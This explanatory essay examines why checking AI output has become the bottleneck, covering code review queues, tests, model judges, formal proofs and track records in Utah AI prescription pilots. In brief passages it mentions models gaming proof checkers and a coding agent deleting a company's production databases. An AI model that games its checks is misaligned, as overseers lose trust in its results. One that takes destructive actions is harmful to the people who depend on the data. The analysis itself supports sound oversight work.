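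Reviewers also used to read a careful colleague's code quickly and spend more time on a beginner's, but they can no longer rely on that distinction. One interviewee now feels obliged to treat every pull request as though an intern had written it, because nobody can tell how much of the code even a careful colleague has read. Impatient colleagues make thorough review harder still. Another interviewee said of them that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

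The same thing happens with reports, emails and slides. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to work out what it means or redo it. In their survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% had received some in the previous month, and recipients said each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp sells its services to employers who worry about this kind of problem. The numbers are also rough, because respondents had to guess which work came from AI and how much time they had spent on it. But the mechanism is the same as in the pull request example, whatever the exact figures.

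Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, are more exposed because strangers can send them work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones. Rewards make the problem worse because people can earn money from a correct report and lose almost nothing by sending a wrong one. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops taking any contributions for a while.

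These measures protect reviewers, but they also turn away good work from newcomers. A company has gentler options. It can require authors to have an AI reviewer check their changes before a person sees them, as Newman recommends, or it can count the time reviewers spend on a change when judging the author's productivity. Interviewees at the company in that study said managers instead valued the number of changes that people merged.

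### Checking the work or choosing it

A rival explanation for the small rise in finished software is that people can't decide what to build any faster than before. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* says that product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, compliance, infrastructure and release processes always held software back more than coding did. About half of these are forms of checking, so the list also partly supports the argument that checking is the main constraint. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as what slowed her team down.

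*The Novelty Bottleneck* (March 2026) makes the stronger claim that deciding what to make is the lasting limit. That could be true even if review is the main constraint today. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours: 20 to decide what it should do, 50 to write and 30 to check. If AI writes the code instantly, the feature takes 50 hours, 30 of them spent on checking. If AI also does the checking instantly, the feature still takes 20 hours, so the firm can't work more than five times as fast as before unless it also makes decisions faster.

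The queues that Chen and Stratton found are evidence against the idea that deciding what to build already limits output more than review does. If managers were slow to decide, programmers would run out of things to start, and reviewers would have less to do. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, offered several other reasons why faster coding had not yet produced more features. Engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing and old problems, or companies might be using AI for minor work because they don't trust it with anything important. Those reasons could explain a small rise in output, but not why approvals take 56% longer.

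However, AI has made it easy to build something before anyone has decided whether it is worth building. In Newman's survey, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and only 15% disagreed. Some interviewees said their teams discuss a design less in advance because they can have AI build a version and argue about that. The argument then happens during review. Part of what Chen and Stratton measure as a delay in checking code may therefore be time people spend deciding what they want.

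Evidence from after release gives more support to the rival explanation. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps across four major marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Those apps had already passed whatever checks their makers applied, so slow review can't explain why people didn't use them more. But people have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one, and total use wouldn't capture that improvement.

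In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Hypotheses seem to be waiting for experiments much as code waits for review, which suggests that many scientists have more ideas than they can test. But if most of the new hypotheses are mediocre, the difficult part is choosing which ones to test, and having more of them doesn't help with that.

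Better records could separate the two explanations. Firms could note whether a reviewer sent a change back because the code was wrong or because nobody needed it. They could also measure how long an idea waits before someone starts building it and how long the finished code waits for approval.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company with a long review queue could give randomly chosen teams extra reviewers who know the code, then count the features those teams release and measure how much customers use them. If review is the main constraint, these teams should release more features that people use. If choosing what to build is the constraint, their queues will shorten and they will release more software, but customers will rarely use most of the additions.

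## Tests, proofs and models as checkers

A company with a long review queue can also have software do some of the checking, as most firms in Chen and Stratton's study had begun to do. How much this weakens the premise that checking stays expensive depends on the kind of software and on what it leaves for people to check.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What people still have to do |
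|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program behaved as expected on the inputs tried | Writing good tests | Choose the inputs and judge whatever the tests leave out |
| A model as judge | Another model found the output acceptable | Computing time for each check | Measure how often the judge is wrong |
| A proof checker | The output meets its specification in every case covered | Writing the specification and the proof | Make sure the specification matches what they want |

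### What tests miss

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It usually takes a fraction of a second, and programmers can rerun it after every change. But tests sample only a tiny part of what a program might do. Ten bytes of input, enough for a word or two, can have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different values. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 38 billion years.

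In March 2026, METR published a study of how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model's change to the code counts as a solution if it passes a set of tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks, and either accepted each one or asked for more work. Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

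The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing who or what had written any of the changes. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model as good as the human authors would score 100%. For example, if a model passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 17 of those changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 17% ÷ 68% = 25%, half its test score.

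Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers objected to some changes for quality reasons, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions, and to others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. The result was much the same when METR counted as accepted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

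The rejected human changes show that the maintainers are an imperfect standard too. METR's adjustment corrects for this only if maintainers wrongly reject AI-written changes as often as human ones. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while the human authors had presumably revised their changes until the projects accepted them. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do.

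The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and current models would certainly do better. It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates has narrowed. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were leading when they were released.

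Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from an audit, that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention. For example, a test might call a function by a particular name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check too little of what the instructions request, so an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the fact that programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change to a project and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

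Leading models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests checked too little. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. METR found fewer wrong rejections in its own sample, where the 31 failing changes covered 27 tasks and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would reject valid fixes.

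Some tests don't need an expected answer. Fuzzing feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes, which are a fault in almost any program. This misses faults that don't cause a crash, such as a banking program sending money to the wrong account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of the software. These rules differ between programs and are often unwritten, so no general tool can test for them. A language model can sometimes infer the rules by reading the code. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

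### Models that judge other models

The simplest model judge receives a question, an answer and some criteria, and returns a verdict or a score. Nobody has to write test cases, and the same judge can assess code, essays or legal briefs. But its verdict is also a model output, and can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer it checks.

To evaluate a judge, we need to know how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide both. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and catches no errors.

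Anthropic recently used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, which produced 23,019 candidates. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Few of the reviewed candidates were false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

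The search also gave people much more to check. By 22 May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates, and projects had adopted only 97 fixes. If the unreviewed candidates are as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 19,000 are real. An automatic checker that finds problems can therefore add to people's backlog, at least until they trust it enough to act on its findings without confirming them.

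OpenAI's audit gives some idea of what model judges miss. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times and, with a researcher making the final decision, labelled 200 broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and labelled 249 broken. The agents seldom raised false alarms, since the engineers' most common verdict on every task the agents flagged was that something was wrong with it.

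The two groups differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Finding this fault requires noticing what a test leaves out, which people also find difficult. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks both missed.

A developer can ask several models to vote, but shared mistakes limit the benefit. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If 15% of outputs fool all five judges, each can still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 85% of the time. Adding more judges with the same weakness can't raise that above 85%.

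A judge may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, as the three companies' models did in the Trail of Bits example. It is more likely to find them if it can run the code or has a source that the first model lacked.

It can also help to have the judge start a new conversation for each review. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes using GPT-5.4 Pro to attempt a mathematical problem and Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise the attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro tended to stick with an approach it had pursued through a long conversation. Claude, which read the attempts in a new conversation each time, recommended a change of direction much more readily. This was one project and not a controlled comparison, so differences between the models may partly explain the result.

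### Combining weak judges

A panel of judges can be less accurate than its best member. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If their votes count equally and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

A developer with an answer key could measure each judge's accuracy and give the better judge more weight. Without one, it is often possible to estimate the accuracies from how often the judges agree, which is an example of a technique called weak supervision. In this case, the best judge agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. For each pair, let

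c = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1

This gives 0.16 for each pair that includes the best judge and 0.04 for the remaining pair. If the judges are as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, then

accuracy of the best judge = ½ + ½√(0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04) = 90%

The developer can work out the judge's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. If the votes are weighted correctly, it would take six judges with 60% accuracy, all disagreeing with the best judge, to overrule it.

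*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes Weaver, a 2025 system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that uses weak supervision and very few labelled examples to combine many unreliable verifiers. Shared mistakes are again the weakness, because verifiers that are fooled by the same things agree more often and the system then overestimates their accuracy.

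For a long argument, a judge can check each step instead of only the conclusion. This shows where the reasoning fails, and can catch faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. But false alarms add up over many steps, and an argument whose steps are all valid can still answer the wrong question.

### Spending a limited checking budget

When a reliable check is expensive, it makes sense to save it for doubtful outputs. Hajihashemi and Shen tested a way of doing this with two judges and an "oracle" that they treated as always right. One judge cost a tenth as much as the oracle and the other cost a fifth.

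For each answer, the software chooses one judge and combines its score with the number of the model's other attempts at the question that gave the same answer. It accepts the answer if the combined score is high, rejects it if low, and sends it to the oracle if in between. It also sends the oracle a few randomly chosen answers that it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these checks, it could not detect wrong answers with high scores. The software uses the oracle's verdicts to adjust its thresholds and to learn which judge is better value on the current questions.

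Hajihashemi and Shen compared this method with an earlier one that used a single judge throughout. The target for both methods was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers.

| Questions | Wrong answers accepted, cheap judge | Wrong answers accepted, expensive judge | Wrong answers accepted, combined method | Cost of combined method, relative to using the oracle every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 58% | 16% | 31% |
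| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 37% |
| Trivia | 40% | 33% | 20% | 28% |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% | 26% |

The judges were tiny models, far weaker than current ones, which is why the error rates in the middle columns are large. On the mathematics problems, they gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1. Still, poor judges can cut the cost of checking by around two thirds if a better verifier keeps correcting them.

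The savings may not carry over to real products. On the mathematics and trivia questions, the oracle was GPT-4o, an older language model, so "wrong" means that GPT-4o rejected the answer. On the other two sets, the oracle was a short program with an answer key, which would cost almost nothing to run, but Hajihashemi and Shen assigned it the same price as GPT-4o. A target of accepting up to a fifth of wrong answers would be too lenient for many purposes. The comparison also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing between judges and how much from comparing the model's attempts.

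### A forecast of machine-checked documents

In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will publish documents with a checklist showing that several companies' models have confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent and the central idea is new. Mathematicians and programmers already attach proofs and tests to their work, and he expects the practice to spread as models get better at checking. A tax return could come with a check against each relevant rule, and a legal memo with a check of every citation.

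He therefore suggests that people should ask a model for an answer and a way to verify it. This is similar to the proposal, made in the debate over Wentworth's essay, that suppliers should include a proof with each answer. A checklist also divides a vague question, such as whether a memo is good, into smaller ones that a judge can answer more reliably.

Cunningham thinks language models may be better referees than authors. If so, cheap generation and cheap checking would each make the other more valuable. He sketches an economic model in which someone has several ideas and can pay to find out how good each one is. Suppose each idea has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worthless, and the person checks ideas one at a time until one succeeds.

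| Cost of each check | Expected profit with 1 idea | Expected profit with 10 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | $52 |
| $8 | $2 | $13 |
| $12 | Nothing, because checking doesn't pay | Nothing, because checking doesn't pay |

Nine extra ideas are worth $44 when a check costs $2, but only $11 when it costs $8 and nothing when it costs $12. A model that produces endless ideas is therefore worth little to someone who can't afford to check them, but a cheap, reliable judge would make it worth more.

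Wang's experience gives this view some support. Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, often presented flawed solutions to the problem as correct, but it and the other two models could spot the flaws immediately when prompted to look for them.

Still, some items on Cunningham's checklist are harder to check than others. A model with a search tool can confirm that a cited case exists and compare it with the sentence that cites it. It is harder to confirm that an idea is new, which depends on everything anyone has written, or that a medical treatment works, which depends on what happens to patients. Cunningham recognises this difference and expects reputation to matter more for claims about the outside world. Authors will also be tempted to have a model rewrite a document until it passes every check, and by the selection formula, passing is then weaker evidence than it was on the first draft. Cunningham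 doesn't address this problem, which would be worst with the careless authors readers need the checklist to expose.

### Proofs and the specification problem

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) contrasts tests with proofs. A failed test shows that the program goes wrong on at least one input. A formal proof establishes a claim about every input the specification covers, which no amount of testing could do for the ten-byte program.

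To produce a machine-checked proof, a person or model writes the specification and the proof in a precise language such as Lean or Rocq. A proof checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models very well. A hallucinated step does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Retrying is much safer here than with an ordinary check, because a proof checker is a small program that experts have examined closely and is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

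A model that games its checks might find a fault in them that people have missed. Keles reports that mathematicians now consider this possibility when a new Lean proof appears, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate these proofs.

The larger risk is a valid proof of an inadequate specification, as with the shell-level contracts for C programs. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that "the output is in order". A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification needs several additions before it rules out every wrong answer for the list 3, 1, 3.

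| What the specification requires | A wrong output that still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | None |

Even the last version doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function could have a valid proof even if it tried every possible arrangement of the list until it found one in order. For 20 different numbers, that could mean 2.4 quintillion arrangements, which would take 77 years at a billion per second.

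A proof saves people the most work when the specification is much shorter than the thing it describes, since they can read the specification and ignore the rest. Sorting is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is and can define it in a sentence or two. Keles doubts that this approach will ever work for a user interface. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which has guidelines and preferences but no formula.

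A precise specification can also leave out what matters most. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a digital signature program, written in C, with two connected proofs. One shows that the program does what its specification describes. The specified method might still allow forgeries, so the developers also formalised a proof that the method resists forgery. They write that producing both proofs would have been prohibitively difficult before the models of 2026.

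Writing a proof can be useful even if nobody relies on the result. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. From a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real and explain that formalising a program forces its author to state assumptions that are easy to overlook.

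But they add that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof about a Lean description of a program applies to the program only if the description is accurate. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing what to model. They work for a company that sells this service, so they have a reason to stress this point, but the sorting example supports it.

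### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A project on this scale would have been impractical for people. An earlier effort to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

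The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Each already had at least one small program that feeds it test inputs, and Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Fuzzing tries a large sample of inputs and looks for crashes, whereas each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. Each proof shows that the test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof.

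"It doesn't crash" was a clever specification because it means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to write down what each one is supposed to do. Ruling out memory errors is also valuable because attackers often exploit them to take over computers.

For the same reason, the proofs don't show that any library gives the right results. An image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy them. They also don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the 239 test programs never use.

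The proofs also apply to only one type of processor, RISC-V. Claude worked on compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, and compiling the same library for the processors in most laptops and phones produces different instructions. Keles points out that working on compiled code has an advantage, because people no longer have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions. They still have to trust the project's mathematical description of the processor and of the Linux operating system. A mistake in either could invalidate a guarantee without making any proof fail.

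Keles thinks it is a mistake to call software "formally verified" without naming the properties proved. When proofs took experts years, readers could assume the experts had chosen properties worth proving, and other researchers examined the work and built on it. Even then, the results had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and no community of reviewers can give that much work the same attention. A proof may now involve very little human labour. In an example from *Who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents wrote their own version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it in Lean without supervision.

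### Checking AI mathematics

Mathematics has an advantage over most software because the specification is often a single statement that people have studied for years. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days that year, working largely by itself. The Lean proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

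A reader can confirm that the theorem is true without reading those lines, by checking the statement at the end, which takes a minute, and trusting Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a multi-year project to formalise the theorem, conceded in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic had beaten him to it. He also noted that Claude followed a version of the argument from 1995, whereas his project is formalising a more modern one. Lean accepts either version, but such differences matter to people who want to learn from a proof.

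Claude was formalising a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been an open question. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, with creases and corners allowed in the matching, also matches it smoothly, without them. A single exception is enough to refute this, and the model constructed one.

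OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof that covers only some of their claims. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean confirmed that the conjecture is false, using only standard assumptions and leaving no gaps. The papers also argue, for instance, that there are infinitely many exceptions. The Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, and specialists have started checking it in the usual way.

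The leading paper also reaches the main result by a different route from the Lean proof. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who now works on Lean, helped develop the theory behind that paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the theory used, but joked that this route might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof. Morrison has started writing one and invites other people to point their AIs at the missing parts. Readers can therefore rely on the model's existing Lean proof immediately, but have to wait before relying on its other argument about the same question.

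Without a complete formal proof, checking a solution can take longer than finding it. Wang's project answered a 2012 question about AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules into one accurate classifier. After choosing each rule, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong. Researchers had observed the weights settling into a repeating cycle and asked whether they always do.

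The counterexample, from April 2026, joins two small learning problems, and AdaBoost works on one at a time in short bursts. Each problem has a number that measures how far it is from settling down. Each burst goes to the problem with the larger number and multiplies that number by about 0.31 for the first problem or 0.45 for the second. In the long run, the first problem gets about 40.26% of the bursts. The exact share is irrational, meaning it can't be written as a fraction. If the weights settled into a repeating cycle, the share would be a fraction, so the weights never settle into one.

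GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 needed about two weeks and more than 100 prompts to find this construction. Verifying it took more than another month. Wang attributes the long verification to gaps and ambiguities in the models' explanations, and to the length of the argument, which was closely tied to computer calculations. Asking the models to criticise the solution reduced the number of false claims but didn't catch every error.

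Software checked part of the argument. One program uses exact arithmetic to confirm 16 statements about specific numbers and formulas, and a second program repeats the most important checks with different mathematical software. But people had to verify the reasoning that connects the statements to the conclusion. The two programs also follow the same specification and share some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. Wang therefore lists each statement beside the proof step that uses it, so that a reader can compare them.

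Wang still considers the models a great help, since the problem had been open for well over a decade and a month of tedious checking is much less work than solving it. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shortened the proof and reduced the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500. A model that can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days could probably also produce a Lean proof of the AdaBoost result, which would save the next reviewer most of the month of checking.

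The reviewer would still have to confirm that the formal statement answers the question the researchers asked in 2012. In their version, for every rule that AdaBoost can choose, the opposite rule is also available. Wang's main theorem doesn't include these opposite rules, so a valid proof of it would have left the original question open. Wang therefore added a second result that includes them.

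## Using outputs without checking each one

Tests, proofs and model judges make checking easier, but people also rely on many things they never check. Programmers don't read the machine code that a compiler produces, and managers don't redo a good colleague's calculations. Compilers and colleagues make mistakes, but checking for them every time would usually take more effort than dealing with the few that matter.

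Many uses of language models need even less trust. Someone who asks for ten café names can ignore nine bad ones, and someone who asks why a printer won't connect learns within minutes whether the advice works. If models become as dependable as compilers, people won't need to check outputs before relying on them for many other tasks too.

People trust compilers for reasons that don't apply to a language model's answers. Thousands of programmers use the same version of a compiler, so a fault tends to affect many of them, and somebody reports it. A language model writes a new answer for each person, which nobody else has tried. A colleague's work is also new each time, but a manager knows how the colleague's earlier work turned out. To use a model's answers without checking each one, people need a similar record of how often the model has been wrong.

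### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model gets a share *q* of its outputs wrong, and each output is independent of the others. The chance that *n* outputs in a row are all correct is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the error rate *q* is 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 correct outputs in a row is about 5%. So after such a run, we can be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.3%. In general, after *n* correct outputs in a row, the 95% upper limit on *q* is about 3/*n*.

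| Checked outputs, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At 15 minutes each, 30,000 checks take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work. If the checks find a single error, the number required rises to about 47,000. A checker who misses a quarter of errors, as the analyst did in the worked example, would have to find no errors in 40,000 outputs to support the same claim.

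Utah is testing this approach on prescriptions. Since October 2025, it has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Even if the first 250 contained no errors, the AI could still be wrong as often as once in 83 renewals, or about once in 417 if all 1,250 contained none.

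In a second Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The second target allows up to nine disagreements, and with nine in 1,000, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.6%.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the risk in cases of disagreement ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". It also reported no serious safety incidents, but a doctor was still approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

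Slides from the State of Utah also report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but if two doctors disagree about one renewal in 100, their agreement with the AI can't establish that it makes only one error in 10,000. The doctors who reviewed the interactions also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

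### When a record stops applying

The 3/*n* rule works only if future outputs resemble past ones. Doctronic said its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). The company's proposal to the state gives the same figure for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Renewing a blood pressure drug is probably easier than treating a new complaint, but a record in one task doesn't measure the error rate in the other.

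Errors can also occur together. If an AI has learned a wrong rule about one drug, it may get every renewal of that drug wrong. In the extreme case, 30,000 renewals spread over 100 drugs count as only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from one in 10,000 to 3%. Doctronic's original list had 192 drugs, so 250 renewals would average 1.3 per drug, and some drugs might not come up.

Utah has since changed the terms so that each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. This is a much better test, although a rare drug in a common group could still leave the first phase with few prescriptions of its own.

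A new version of the model can invalidate the record. A firm that checks 100 outputs a day needs 300 days to reach 30,000, and by then it may have replaced the model. It can save time by keeping old cases with their correct answers and running each new version on them, which takes little work if software can compare the answers. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes those cases, it may do well on them without improving on others, so a clean record is then weak evidence of reliability.

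### Checking afterwards

A firm that can't rule out errors can limit the damage they do. If a new version has a fault, the damage before anyone stops it is roughly

outputs per day × share wrong × days until someone notices × loss per error

A staged release limits the harm a new version can do before staff notice a problem, because only a few users get it at first. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, one in 1,000 answers is harmful, and staff need a day to notice. A full release produces 1,000 harmful answers in that time, while a release to 1% of users produces about ten. However, staff are more likely to overlook ten errors than 1,000.

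Monitoring for signs of trouble, such as crashes or complaints, helps people notice errors sooner. Rollback, or returning to the previous version, stops further errors but doesn't necessarily repair earlier ones.

A sampling audit is meant to catch errors that cause no obvious trouble. Suppose a company renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are harmful. A random 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. If a new version raised the number to 100, the 5% sample would include about five, and almost certainly at least one. Audits of this size can therefore detect a large increase in errors but will often miss rare ones. Even when the sample includes a harmful renewal, the patient may have taken the drug before a doctor reads the file.

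How well these methods work depends on whether an error becomes visible in time and whether anyone can reverse it.

| | Reversible | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Visible soon | An email sent to the wrong department | A deleted database with no backup |
| Visible late or never | A wrong figure in an internal report | A mistake in a will |

When a model sorts email, staff can correct its mistakes afterwards. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 messages a day and the model sends 3% of them to the wrong department. The staff who receive those 30 messages notice and forward them, which takes five minutes each, or 150 minutes a day. Checking every message first would take 500 minutes at 30 seconds each, so the firm saves almost six hours a day by not checking. The firm can also estimate the error rate without extra checks by counting the forwarded messages. If that number jumps from 30 to 100 after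 an update, the firm can return to the old version the same day. It would still need a separate rule for urgent messages, such as a report of a gas leak.

Skipping individual checks is a poor fit for drafting wills. Suppose a law firm uses a model to write 500 wills a year, and 1% contain a mistake that changes who inherits. Most of these mistakes are discovered only after the client has died and can no longer correct them. If that happens 20 years later on average, the firm will have written about 10,000 wills, 100 of them faulty, by the time a typical mistake from the first year appears. The firm could therefore infer almost nothing from years without a complaint. Checking each will thoroughly for half an hour would take 50 hours per mistake found, which is well worth it to prevent a house from going to the wrong person.

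Some actions are hard to reverse even when the error is obvious. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. Monitoring can't restore deleted data, so a company has to block such commands in advance or keep backups that the agent can't reach.

Prescription renewals are harder to classify. A patient may notice a bad reaction within days, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide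 care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### Should people still read code?

Checking outputs after they are in use works better in software than in medicine, because developers can release a change gradually and usually restore the previous version. Some engineers have concluded that people no longer need to read the code.

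In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (February 2026) announced that people at the company StrongDM must not write or review code. Its agents work from specifications and usage scenarios, writing and testing programs until the results are satisfactory. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration before the announcement, described this as the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption. The name comes from factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

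The programmer William Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, has also stopped reading code, though he admits that this "isn't safe". He thinks he has to accept the risk to gain the speed of having AI write the code. He uses automated rules to block common faults and has several different models review each change. One is given only the change, another the whole project and another only the specification. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished product, because he doesn't want the checks to come from the same source as the code.

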